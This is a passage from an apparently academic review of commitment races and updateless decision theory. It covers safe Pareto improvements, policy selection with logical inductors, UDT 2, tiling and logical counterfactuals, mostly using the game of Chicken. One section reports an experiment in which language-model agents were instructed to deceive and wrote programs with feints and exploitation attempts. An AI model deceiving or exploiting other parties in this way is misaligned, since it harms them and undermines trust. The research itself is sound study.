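Without the option to concede, every outcome except the crash has the same total of 6, and payments alone can't produce an SPI. The same is true of the earlier Chicken game when ε = 0.5. For these cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add an outside bettor. The drivers agree to take a real outcome worth 6 in total whatever they write. If both write "dare", they pay 24 to the holder of a security, which leaves each with −9, as a crash would have. They sell the security to the bettor beforehand and split the price. If each driver dares one time in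 six, as in the mixed equilibrium, the security is worth 24 × (1/6)² = 2/3. The drivers still lose as much when both dare, but the bettor receives the 24 that a crash would have destroyed.

The drivers must not have committed to any strategy before the sale, since they could otherwise raise the price by committing to strategies that make a clash more likely. Agents that have already raced to commit can't meet this condition, so the scheme would have to be in place before the race starts.

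Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player to find out how often SPIs exist. Allowing payments made token-game SPIs much more common and more valuable. It also tended to worsen the players' disagreement over which SPI to choose, because payments let them redistribute the gains. A player could therefore benefit from committing early to its favourite SPI. But if the players fail to agree on one, they play the original game, so they lose only the improvement.

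### Language models that read each other's programs

Most of this theory assumes that agents can understand one another's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested language models on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time on code with comments removed and program names disguised, and 84% of the time on code with every name scrambled. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

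These error rates would matter in Chicken, where always daring is worthwhile for Alice only if the predictor misreads her no more than about 9% of the time. The comparison is rough, because predicting cooperation is a different task and newer models are much better at programming.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, all based on the model Kimi K2, write programs that could read each other. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting their opponents, and others to use deception wherever it would help. The deceptive agents wrote programs with feints and attempts at exploitation, but didn't do substantially better than their opponents.

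This is mildly encouraging, but the agents had little reason to race. They could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own before each of ten rounds, so no commitment lasted. Neither game was Chicken, where a stubborn program gains if the other side adapts to it.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies binding agreements between language models. The models negotiate before a trading game starts, and another model turns any agreement into a structured contract. Researchers can use this design to study whether vague wording makes enforcement fail, a problem that could also affect commitments as flexible as Clifton's.

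None of these experiments tests whether models would adopt an SPI. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to examine whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether giving them material on SPIs improves their choices. Its researchers have so far found that models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial background material, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

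## Whether a bounded agent can choose a policy before it has thought

A logically updateless driver in a game of Chicken has to judge its policies by beliefs it held before it worked out what other drivers would do. Defenders of the remedy think an agent can still choose well enough to protect itself. Critics expect it to choose badly, and worse the more it hurries.

Standard decision theory offers little help because the agents it describes never have to choose before they have thought. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the dominant theories of rational choice assume logical omniscience, meaning that an agent can carry out every computation relevant to its decision.

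### Handing control to a cleverer successor

Scott Garrabrant, who helped develop the theory of logical induction described below, argued in 2017 that empirical updatelessness is easy and logical updatelessness is hard. In the usual models of updatelessness, the agent can already calculate anything and is only waiting for observations. It can therefore write down at the start what to do after each observation, and its later selves can follow the list without thinking. In doing so, the agent hands control to a simple policy that it understands.

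A logically updateless agent's later selves are more capable than it is because they have had longer to think. It can't list everything they might work out, so it has to choose a complicated program and let it run. In effect, it hands control to a stronger agent that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant groups this with other problems of delegation, such as people trying to get a powerful AI system to do what they want. The weaker party starts out in control because it designs the stronger one, but it may lose that control.

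In Chicken, an early version of A could write the instruction "dare, except against drivers who would dare whatever I did". A later version would have to decide which drivers those are. The early version can't check whether the later one will decide this sensibly or make an exception for every driver who looks determined.

*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) describes a related obstacle. An observation is "plannable" if the agent could decide in advance how to react to it, and "unplanned" if it couldn't or didn't. To choose a good plan, A needs estimates of how often drivers dare and how they respond to its policy. A gets these estimates from long calculations, and would have chosen a different plan if the results had been different. So A is already reacting to information that its plan doesn't cover. It could extend the plan to cover those results, but choosing the longer plan would take more calculations,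 which the plan wouldn't cover either.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

To choose a policy by its early beliefs, an agent needs a way to form beliefs about calculations it hasn't finished. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced in 2016, is the leading theory of how to form them. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over successive stages of computation, called "days".

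The theory treats these probabilities as market prices. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If a share in "the 10,000th digit of pi is even" costs 50 cents, the inductor gives that statement a probability of 50%. Simple programs trade the shares, and the inductor sets prices so that no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If some pattern in the digits of pi were easy to spot, a trader could profit from it until the prices reflected it.

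The usual test counts an agent's beliefs as rational only if no bookmaker could offer a set of bets that the agent would accept and be certain to lose money on. But a bookmaker who has done more calculation than the agent can always find such bets. Demski and colleagues explain that logical induction therefore uses a weaker test, which requires only that an agent's beliefs are not *easy* to exploit.

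The theory's guarantees mostly concern the long run. Given enough time, the inductor's beliefs become consistent with one another, and it learns to trust its future beliefs over its present ones. But its beliefs on any early day can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues call this early prior "terrible", and they doubt that an agent should bind itself to whatever it would have wanted then.

Another difficulty is that a logical inductor has no prior to go back to. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows why this matters with an agent that can take $5 or $10 and knows whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1. A powerful predictor thinks the two values are equally likely. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large bonus, provided the predictor thinks it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0.

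Suppose the bonus is $100. An agent that takes $5 on a 0 and $10 on a 1 gets (5 + 110)/2 = $57.50 on average. But an agent that acts on its knowledge of the bit takes $10 either way. If the bit is 0, it can't get the bonus, and if the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0. Garrabrant compares this to poker and to keeping secrets, where people accept a small disadvantage to behave the same way whether or not they have something to hide. An agent with an ordinary prior could ignore the bit and choose its policy using that prior. A logical inductor's prices don't change by conditioning on one new fact at a time, so it has no such prior to return to.

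### Choosing a policy early and using it late

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gets around this by using an early state of the inductor as a substitute for the prior. Let Pₙ be the inductor's beliefs on day n, when the agent has to act, and let f(n) be some much earlier day. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the inductor until day f(n).
2. It lists some policies. Each is a program that takes the beliefs of day n as its input and gives an action as its output.
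3. It uses its beliefs on day f(n) to estimate the expected utility of following each policy, and selects the policy with the highest estimate. Occasionally it selects one at random instead, so that it can learn what the others lead to.
4. It runs the inductor until day n, gives Pₙ to the selected program, and does what the program recommends.

The agent can use everything it learns by day n, but only in the way it chose on day f(n). In Chicken, it might choose "always dare" or "swerve if I am at least 90% sure that the other driver will dare". The list of policies has to grow slowly with n. If it grows too fast, the top-rated policy is likely to rank first only because the inductor has overrated it.

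Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem devised by Gary Drescher, shows what the method can do. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. In Drescher's version, the player has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's whole calculation to find out whether the closed box is full. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes gets it another $1,000, so a player that best-responds to this knowledge takes both. The predictor can foresee this from the way the player reasons, so it leaves the closed box empty and the player gets only $1,000.

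Suppose the player acts on day 1,000, the predictor can calculate only until day 100, and the player chooses its policy on day 10. On day 10, the player doesn't know what the predictor will conclude, but it can expect the predictor to reproduce the player's choice of policy. The policy of taking one box, whatever the player learns later, therefore looks worth $1,000,000, and the policy of taking both looks worth $1,000. The player chooses the first policy and keeps to it on day 1,000, though by then it knows that the box is full.

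The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the player will take only one box, the player can take both just under 5% of the time and gain about $50 on average. If the amount in the box is proportional to the predictor's confidence, the player should always take only one box.

A reply in *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* describes another policy, in which the player resolves to take one box if it ever finds a proof that the predictor expects it to take both. Such a proof would then be wrong, which makes the predictor less likely to find one. A player that has thought for too long already has the proof and regards the prediction as a fixed fact, so it sees no reason to adopt this policy.

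An agent that uses policy selection also pays in the mugging over a digit of pi, as long as the inductor can't compute the digit by day f(n). In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent's program only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do it than never exist. It will plant them if it chooses its policy before it can tell whether it exists. But if its starting knowledge includes facts about itself, it may be able to tell from the start.

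In each case, the agent has to choose late enough to understand the problem and early enough not to know the answer.

| Problem | What the agent must understand before choosing | What it must not yet have worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Simulates Predictor | The predictor responds to its policy | What the predictor concludes |
| Mugging over a digit of pi | The terms of the offer | The digit |
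| Planting flowers | The creator checks its program | Whether it exists |
| Chicken | How often drivers dare whatever its policy is | Whether this driver will dare |

An agent can understand an offer that depends on a distant digit of pi in a moment, but it may need years to compute the digit, so it has a long interval in which to choose a policy. In Chicken that interval may be very short, because A learns how often drivers dare by studying drivers, and the same study may tell it what B will do.

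### Letting the agent decide when to stop

Policy selection fixes in advance the day on which the agent chooses its policy. UDT 2, an earlier proposal by Wei Dai, lets the agent decide how long to think. Dai sent it to a private mailing list in January 2011 and later reposted it in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*.

Dai's motivating case is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that follow UDT. A has 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation and B has vastly more. While B is working out what to do, it is likely to simulate A by accident, learn A's choice, and then defect. Dai thinks A should rewrite itself as a program K, which simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn into K within a time limit. If B discovers that A has done this, it can also prove that A will defect unless B becomes K in time, so B rewrites itself as K too.

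To reach this solution, an agent must choose between programs it could become, and it must consider how others will respond to the time it takes to choose. Dai suggested that the agent interrupt its reasoning at regular intervals and ask what would happen if it became each possible program now. The options always include thinking further and asking again later. Dai thought this would also solve Agent Simulates Predictor, but when he reposted the idea he said he wasn't very happy with it.

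UDT 2 removes the need for a designer to choose f(n), but the agent still has to judge the value of further thought by its early beliefs. Suppose A has thought about Chicken for a minute and believes that 5% of drivers dare regardless. Committing to dare then looks worth −0.5. It expects that another hour of study would raise this to −0.4, because it could recognise some of those drivers and swerve. But it thinks there is a probability w that B will commit to dare in the meantime, leaving A with −1. Waiting therefore looks worth

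(1 − w) × (−0.4) + w × (−1) = −0.4 − 0.6w

and A stops thinking if w is above 1/6. All of these figures come from one minute's thought. If 25% of drivers really dare regardless, committing will cost A an average of 2.5, and it should have waited however large w was.

Demski concluded in 2019 that UDT 2 would need early beliefs that were at least good enough for the agent to recognise how poor they were. Ideally, these beliefs would already reflect everything the agent might later work out, so that a policy chosen early would respond well to later results. He knew of no way to produce such beliefs.

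### How early to choose

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* has no principled way to choose f(n), and Demski calls the method a "dirty hack". Choosing earlier lets the agent accept muggings over digits that are easier to compute, but the agent also gives weight to crazier possibilities and takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies. Even a good choice of f(n) doesn't solve every problem. In one that Demski calls Troll Bridge, a troll destroys a bridge whenever the agent crosses it as one of its random experiments. According to Demski's proof sketch, the agent eventually proves that crossing is a bad idea and from then on crosses only as a random experiment, even though crossing for any other reason would have been safe. A slower f(n) delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it.

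A reader asked whether the agent could use its beliefs from an even earlier day, f(f(n)), to decide how to use those from day f(n). This would leave the most important choice to an even less informed agent. Another commenter thought it would be better in principle to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An agent that updates on too little may give up control to beings that people don't think exist, while one that updates on too much may miss chances to cooperate.

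Agents can also race through their choice of f(n). Suppose B can follow A's reasoning for ten minutes before B has to commit. If A settles its policy within that time, B can read the policy and respond to it. If A is still undecided, B may dare because it expects A to give way. A therefore wants to settle its policy within ten minutes. But if A can follow B's reasoning for only five minutes, B wants to settle within five, and if A expects this, it may try to finish sooner still. A driver with a smaller f(n) chooses its policy earlier in logical time, with a worse estimate of how many others will dare. Demski expected the game to change dramatically when agents had different f(n), and said that nobody yet knew what games between such agents would look like.

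Soto prefers a version in which the early agent keeps learning, but much more slowly than the later one. It would behave much like an agent that follows Demski's Eventual Learning rule. Soto thinks no method can solve the problems this version leaves, because an agent can't both update and not update on the same fact. Someone replied that the agent isn't really choosing between the two, because it could know what the other agent will do without using this knowledge when it chooses its policy. Using the knowledge only later keeps its choice of policy simple enough for others to follow.

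The reply is right about Agent Simulates Predictor, where even a very short calculation shows that taking one box is better. It helps less in Chicken, where ignoring everything A has learned about B may also exclude information A needs to judge its own policies.

### Universal inductors and the digit of pi

Garrabrant hoped to make early beliefs behave more like an ordinary prior. In *Universal Inductors*, he describes a logical inductor whose beliefs form a proper probability distribution on every day, not only in the limit. It starts without any theorems and adds them by conditioning. This seemed to let the agent return to a state before it had learned a given fact.

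*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains what went wrong with one decision theory built on this idea. The agent was updateless about which logical theory was true, but not about the results of its own computations. Garrabrant concluded that universal inductors don't work for this purpose.

The mugging over a digit of pi raised further doubts. In a version that one researcher developed after a discussion with Demski, a predictor pays $2 if a distant binary digit is 1, provided that the agent would have paid $1 if it had been 0. A universal inductor that has run long enough already knows the digit. Like the player who calculates the digit before answering, it can agree to pay only when the digit is 1, in which case it won't be asked to pay.

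The predictor could again try to prevent this by simulating the agent with a false digit. But some of the inductor's traders calculate pi by familiar methods, and others in ways that are hard to recognise. If the predictor missed enough of the second kind, the simulated agent would still believe the digit was 1 and would agree to pay. An inductor that relied more on familiar methods would believe the false digit and refuse. The predictor would then reward only one of them, because they calculated pi differently. The researcher considered this unfair, and concluded that logical updatelessness has more to do with influencing a predictor's calculation than with caring about mathematically impossible worlds.

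A reader objected that the predictor doesn't need a false digit. Suppose nobody can compute the digit today, but everybody will be able to tomorrow. Today the predictor estimates the probability that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. Tomorrow, if the digit is even, the agent receives $10 with that probability. Today, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50 to the agent if the predictor is accurate. If the digit turns out to be odd, an agent that updates will refuse to pay. The objection seems sound, so an agent can still benefit from choosing a policy before it has calculated.

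Even so, the agent shouldn't choose earlier than it has to. In another example from the same researcher, the agent can first look at an extra bit that matches the deciding bit 75% of the time. Always agreeing to pay is worth $0.50, while agreeing only when the extra bit is 1 is worth $0.625. Looking helps as long as the predictor keeps the extra bit the same when it works out what the agent would have done.

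Demski and colleagues make a similar point with a coin of unknown bias. The agent pays $10 on heads to receive $100 on tails, and sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. They want an agent to treat its own calculations in the same way, using them unless it has a good reason not to, but they don't yet know how to achieve this.

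### Programs for ignoring facts

An agent might try to solve the timing problem by committing early to a rule about which later findings it may use. In February 2024, Soto published a formal account of such commitments. An agent that ignores more facts is more updateless, but many pairs of commitments can't be ranked this way, because each excludes a fact that the other lets the agent use.

A real agent can't list every fact it might learn, so its commitment has to be a program that accepts some facts and rejects others. A program that rejects every statement containing the word "dare" is easy to predict but crude. At the other extreme, the agent could run a copy of its full reasoning on each fact. This is more flexible, but the agent can't predict the result, and the facts the copy is supposed to keep out may influence it. The agent can study a program before adopting it, but studying it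 produces new information that the agent may also have wanted to ignore.

Soto replied to a reader that an agent can reasonably adopt a program without knowing everything the program will do, but that this uncertainty is a reason not to commit while the agent knows too little. He doubted that refining his account would help much in deciding which facts to ignore.

### Outgrowing early mistakes

Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* mentions more hopeful unpublished results by Diffractor. According to Soto, they show that updateless policies are not that hard to compute and earn good payoffs in the long run. But they assume there isn't too much information that an agent would be worse off learning. Learning theory often similarly assumes that a learner won't make an unrecoverable mistake while exploring.

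Diffractor's *UDT1.01* series, which appeared that April, studies environments in which an action's effect on the next observation doesn't depend on what the agent would do elsewhere. Such environments take far fewer numbers to describe. With two actions, two possible observations and five rounds, Diffractor's rough formulas put the count at about 275 billion for a general environment and about 4,000 for a restricted one. The restricted count still grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and exceeds four trillion by round twenty.

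The series also examines whether an agent would be stuck forever with its early stupidity. When deciding what to do in a situation, the agent can compare the probability of that situation with the influence its choice has on earlier events through other agents' predictions. If the influence is larger, the agent tends to follow its early plan, and if the probability is larger, it mostly does what is best in its present situation. In one class of environments, the total influence is limited, so the agent should defer to its early self only about once on average.

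This would reassure an agent with a long life and many separate decisions. A commitment race is harder because a commitment is valuable precisely when it strongly influences what others do beforehand, and deferring to one bad early policy may be enough to start a war. Diffractor also calls the proposed algorithm's assumptions worryingly strong, and could not simply plug a logical inductor into it.

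### Agents that would not rewrite themselves

An updateless agent might choose a reasonable policy and later replace it. Demski and colleagues say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them over time. They sketch proofs of tiling for Dai's UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, and for UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time.

| Result | Main assumptions | Weakness that Demski and colleagues identify |
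|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.1 tiles | Payoffs depend only on the agent's effective behaviour, however it produces that behaviour | A single calculation settles every choice, which isn't feasible for a powerful agent |
| UDT 1.0 tiles | The same, and if another policy is at least as good overall, each of its actions also looks at least as good | The agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that its choices never clash |
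| UDT 1.0 tiles without this broad assumption about clashes | Each act of self-modification changes one other choice, the agent knows it will follow UDT 1.0, and it expects its choices to fit together | The agent must know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it is |

The paper compares the last requirement to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move. The third result is nevertheless the most relevant to bounded agents, because the agent trusts its later choices without being able to predict them, as Garrabrant's delegation argument requires.

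These theorems don't show that the agent's policy is any good. Two drivers who each put the risk at 5% may have no wish to rewrite themselves, and they still crash. The fairness assumption also excludes much of what causes commitment races. If A could rewrite itself as a simpler program that behaves the same way but is easier for B to predict, B might give way to the new program but not the old one, so A's payoff would depend on how it reached its decision. One of Dai's variants of Newcomb's problem also violates the assumption, because the predictor rewards a player for taking one box only if the player decides within a fixed number of steps.

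The theorems are hard to extend to agents that are uncertain about their own calculations. Such an agent's policy has to respond to its whole state of belief, but a sentence describing that state is longer than any sentence to which the state assigns a probability. The agent therefore assigns no probabilities to what it will come to believe. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that does assign them, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that this, with some further conditions, would give a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0. An earlier attempt by Demski and Soto didn't produce a tiling theorem, and Demski and colleagues say the version of UDT it produced isn't very good.

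### What would settle the question

Defenders of the remedy need a rule for when to stop thinking and fix a policy, and a bounded agent has to be able to apply that rule using its early beliefs. They would then have to prove a limit on how much worse the agent does than if it had chosen with full knowledge of the kinds of opponent it might meet. The limit would have to hold after a finite amount of thought, since the agent's only important race may come early, and it would have to hold even when the opponent follows the same rule and can predict the agent. Existing results for logical inductors mostly describe what happens eventually, and Diffractor's results exclude by assumption many of the situations in which learning does harm.

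Critics could settle the matter by proving that every such rule fails badly against some realistic opponent, either because the agent gives way too often or because it and its opponent crash. Soto's argument suggests this but is informal. Demski wrote in 2017 that he would be surprised if there were a principled way to choose f(n), and also surprised if there were nothing formal to say about it.

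Experiments could help show how often the problem arises. Researchers could stop AI systems at different points while they think about a bargaining game, record the policy each would commit to, and compare it with the one it chooses after much longer thought. They could also measure how soon an opponent can predict each system's choice. If good policies usually appear before the systems have worked out what their opponents will do, a sensible f(n) is possible. If the systems need to predict their opponents before they can find a good policy, choosing early enough to avoid exploitation will make their choices worse.

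## Whether the remedy needs a theory of logical counterfactuals

A driver choosing between daring and giving way compares what would happen if it did each. But a driver that is a fixed program will output only one of them, and given its code, the other is as impossible as pi having a different digit. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output. Nobody has a settled account of which such claims are true. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists how to define logical counterfactuals as an open problem in its own right, and asks whether any definition would lead to reasonable decisions.

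An updateless agent seems to rely on logical counterfactuals whenever it asks which policy would have been best. How heavily it relies on them depends on which of these questions it has to answer:

- Its own output: what would follow if A's program, which in fact outputs "swerve", had output "dare"?
- A mathematical fact: what would follow if the 10,000th decimal digit of pi were odd, when it is really even?
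- The other driver's response: how would B's commitment differ if A had a different policy?

### Changing one's own output

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) review the usual ways of working out what an action would lead to and find a fault in each.

One way to evaluate an action that an agent may not take is to use conditional probabilities. The probability of a crash, given that A dares, is the probability that A dares and crashes divided by the probability that A dares. If A is certain that it will swerve, this is zero divided by zero. If A is slightly uncertain, the probability is defined but may be wrong. Suppose an agent takes its best action only when cosmic rays have damaged its computer. Given that it takes this action, its computer is probably damaged, so it would expect to need a costly reset, even though the action wouldn't cause the damage.

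Causal decision theory instead changes the action and holds fixed everything that the action doesn't physically affect. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1. The calculation compares cases in which identical programs act differently, which they can't do, though many decision theorists accept the result.

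An agent could also search for a proof that some policy leads to the best outcome, then for a proof that some policy leads to the second best, and so on. This can go wrong because a false statement implies everything. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always outputs "Low" in a game where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output "Med", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Med", it gets 3. The search may therefore recommend Med.

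This fault disappears when the program under study is the search itself. If the search found a proof that it wouldn't choose some policy, it would then choose that policy, which contradicts the proof. But the method assumes a device that can tell whether a proof exists at all, which no bounded agent has. It also gives no guidance when a policy's outcome is only probable.

### Changing a digit of pi

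One can in principle rerun the physics with a coin turned over to find out what would have happened if it had landed the other way. But one can't rerun arithmetic with a different digit of pi, because the assumption contradicts the rules needed for the calculation. If the digit were odd, would every program that computes pi print something else, or only the predictor's? Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail in such a case and what else would fail with them, but they aren't sure that the question means anything.

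An early proposal relied on proof length. Adding the false statement "the digit is odd" to ordinary arithmetic makes it inconsistent, but any proof of the contradiction may be very long. If there is a short proof from these assumptions that the player pays, then paying counts as what the player would have done. There can't also be a short proof that the player refuses, because the two proofs together would quickly refute the assumption. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* casts doubt on a related conjecture by Garrabrant. It gives a case where arithmetic proves that one statement implies a second, and doesn't prove that it implies the second's negation, yet the second intuitively isn't a consequence of the first.

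A player that hasn't computed the digit can avoid this difficulty, since it is only uncertain which of two answers is right. One participant in these discussions suggested that even a player that knows the digit could make use of that uncertainty by negotiating with an ignorant version of itself, which cares about a version that "knows" the opposite. The impossible version matters only because the ignorant one can't yet rule it out. In Nesov's game, however, the predictor knows the digit and still has to judge what the player would have done if the digit had been different.

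### Changing another driver's commitment

If B's program takes A's policy as an input, anyone can find out how B would respond to a different policy by running the program on it. This is how the predictor chose its reply to each of Alice's four policies. A's designer can do something similar by installing a different program in A's car. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* contrasts someone outside a decision problem, who can substitute different agents and compare the results, with an agent inside it, who sees only the situation as it is.

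The question is harder if B relies on something that is only correlated with A's choice. Suppose B dares because cars from A's factory usually swerve. If A had dared, the factory's other cars might have behaved differently too if they share A's code, but not if A is a one-off. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. This correlation is easy to state, but the agent would have to recognise it in the opponent's code, which might be in another programming language or deliberately obscure.

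They also discuss a game by Slepnev that resembles a commitment race. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars it wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Having heard that the agent is very good at prediction, the human writes 9. The agent, which uses the proof method, works out that the human has written 9, so it writes 1.

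The agent's arithmetic is correct. It takes the 9 as fixed in its proofs, and writing 1 is the best response to a 9. To do better, it would have to know whether the human would have written 5 if the agent had been the kind that refuses. That depends on how the human formed an opinion of the agent, so the agent can't infer it from the 9.

### What each form of the remedy uses

| What driver A does | Must it judge its own other outputs? | Must it judge B's response to other policies? | Must it imagine a different mathematical fact? |
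|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out a fixed rule of always daring | No | No | No |
| Chooses the best policy before running B's program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runs B's program, then works out what it would have chosen earlier | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A driver can follow a fixed rule without a theory of logical counterfactuals. But someone had to choose the rule, and choosing it well required judging how other drivers would respond to it.

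The last row comes from the idea that an agent can commit after the fact by asking what it would have decided before it learned of B's commitment. Once A has run B's program and seen it output "dare", an output of "swerve" is as impossible as an odd digit. To recreate its earlier choice, A has to treat "swerve" as possible again and decide what else would have been different. So the version of the remedy that is meant to remove the hurry, by letting an agent choose its policy later, also depends most on a theory of logical counterfactuals.

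### A coin too hard to settle

Even an agent that starts out ignorant may have trouble with a mathematical coin. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* (Demski, 2018) showed why with a model of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is a mathematical statement and everyone reasons by proof. If the statement is true and the agent pays, the agent loses 100. If it is false, the agent gets 10,000, provided the predictor can prove "if the statement is true, the agent pays". In all other cases the agent gets 0.

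The agent can find only short proofs, while the predictor can find medium ones, which are long enough to simulate the agent. Only a long proof can settle whether the coin is true. For each choice, the agent looks for short proofs of what it would get if the coin were true and if it were false. It then makes the choice with the highest total it has found.

| | Coin true | Coin false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
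| The agent pays | −100 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| The agent refuses, and only a long proof settles the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent refuses, and a medium proof shows that the coin is false | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The agent can prove that paying yields 9,900, because the predictor would discover by simulation that the agent pays. Refusing could yield 10,000 because a false statement implies everything. If a medium proof showed that the coin was false, the predictor could prove "if the coin is true, the agent pays" about any agent, including one that always refuses. The model rules this out by assuming that the coin is hard, so the agent finds no proof that refusing is better, and it pays.

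The commenter pointed out that this apparent success doesn't come from knowing that the coin is hard. To know that, the agent would have to prove that no medium proof settles the coin. This is at least as difficult as proving that medium proofs never lead to a contradiction, since a contradiction would prove anything, including the coin's value. Short proofs can't establish this. The agent pays only because it never finds out what refusing is worth, which leaves 9,900 as the only total it has. The commenter concluded that an agent too weak to settle a coin is also too weak to know that the coin is hard, and expected logical induction to have the same problem.

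Demski replied that an agent with probabilities could guess that a coin is hard, from experience or from the assumptions that cryptographers rely on, and that without grounds for such a guess it would be right to allow for an easy coin. The payoffs in the model support him. Suppose the agent treats the coin as fifty-fifty and thinks it is hard with probability h. Paying is worth 4,950 and refusing is worth 5,000 × (1 − h), so the agent should pay whenever h is above 1%, which is far less certainty than a proof would give.

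The commenter allowed that Demski might be right, and suggested that the agent could then spend a short, fixed time using its current probabilities to choose a successor program, and run that program. Demski answered that probabilities formed so quickly might be terrible, which brings back the problem of when to choose.

Chicken leaves much less room for error. A has to be more than 90% sure that B will respond to its policy before it dares, whereas the agent in the mugging had to be only 1% sure that the coin was hard. Learned probabilities may well be good enough for the mugging and still lead A into a crash.

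The fifty-fifty estimate also depends on a choice. Demski gives the example of a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime, and asks how many primality tests the agent should use before it judges the offer. Suppose the number has about a hundred digits, and the agent pays $100 if it isn't prime and would have received $10,000 if it were.

| What the player has checked | Chance that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
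|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| It is odd | about 1 in 115 | −$12 |
| It is odd and not a multiple of 3 | about 1 in 77 | $32 |

Demski sees no natural place to stop checking. One more check turns a bad policy into a good one, and a complete test would show that the number isn't prime and that the prize was never available.

The way the predictor picks its statements also matters. Another commenter raised an offer that pays out only if the second prime number is 4. Demski and the commenter came to agree that a player should refuse if the predictor searches for complicated false statements, however unsure the player is about each one. If the predictor picks true and false statements equally often, Demski thought paying might be part of a good policy even when the statement was absurd.

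### Who receives the gain

Demski's essay distinguishes two kinds of benefit from not updating. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a player that decides to take one box before working out the prediction gets the million dollars itself. He calls such cases all-upside. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, because the player who hands over the money gets nothing for it. The benefit goes to other possible selves that the player no longer believes in, so whether the policy is worthwhile depends entirely on the prior.

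A reader objected that the gain goes to a different possible self in both cases. The reader argued that the cases differ because the player in Agent Simulates Predictor can prevent its own bad situation from arising, while the mugged player will exist whatever it does. Demski agreed and added that ruling out possible worlds through all-upside choices is definitely an improvement, while mixed-upside choices are a gamble.

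Deterring a best-responder in Chicken is all-upside. The other driver predicts Alice's policy of always daring and swerves, so she gets 0 instead of −1. Standing firm against a driver who has already committed, and would have done so whatever her policy was, is mixed-upside. She loses nine points by following a policy that would have deterred other drivers she might have met, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how common she initially thought unyielding drivers were.

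When A sees that B has thrown out its steering wheel, A may not know why. If B did it because it expected A to give way, a firm policy would have prevented it, and A itself would have benefited. If B never looked at A, holding firm now only causes a crash. To tell these cases apart, A has to know how B's commitment depends on A's policy. The two updateless drivers who each put the risk at 5% are in the mixed-upside case, since neither looked at the other before choosing.

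Demski suspected that all-upside and mixed-upside cases need different mechanisms. Strong general guarantees might be possible for all-upside cases, while mixed-upside cases would need a messier compromise. An agent that handled only all-upside cases would deter drivers who respond to its policy and swerve for those who don't, which would prevent many of the crashes that critics of the remedy describe. A driver who responds to its policy could still exploit it by convincingly pretending not to.

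One commenter thought it pointless to study such halfway theories, because an agent would soon rewrite itself to be fully updateless. Demski replied that full updatelessness might be impossible to combine with uncertainty about mathematics, in which case some compromise is necessary. He later said that he still used the distinction but had gained nothing significant from it so far.

### The case that agents need a theory

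In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein say that developing a decision theory suited to generally intelligent agents requires studying counterfactuals with logically impossible premises. In their longer paper, they explain why they don't expect an AI system to find the right theory by improving itself.

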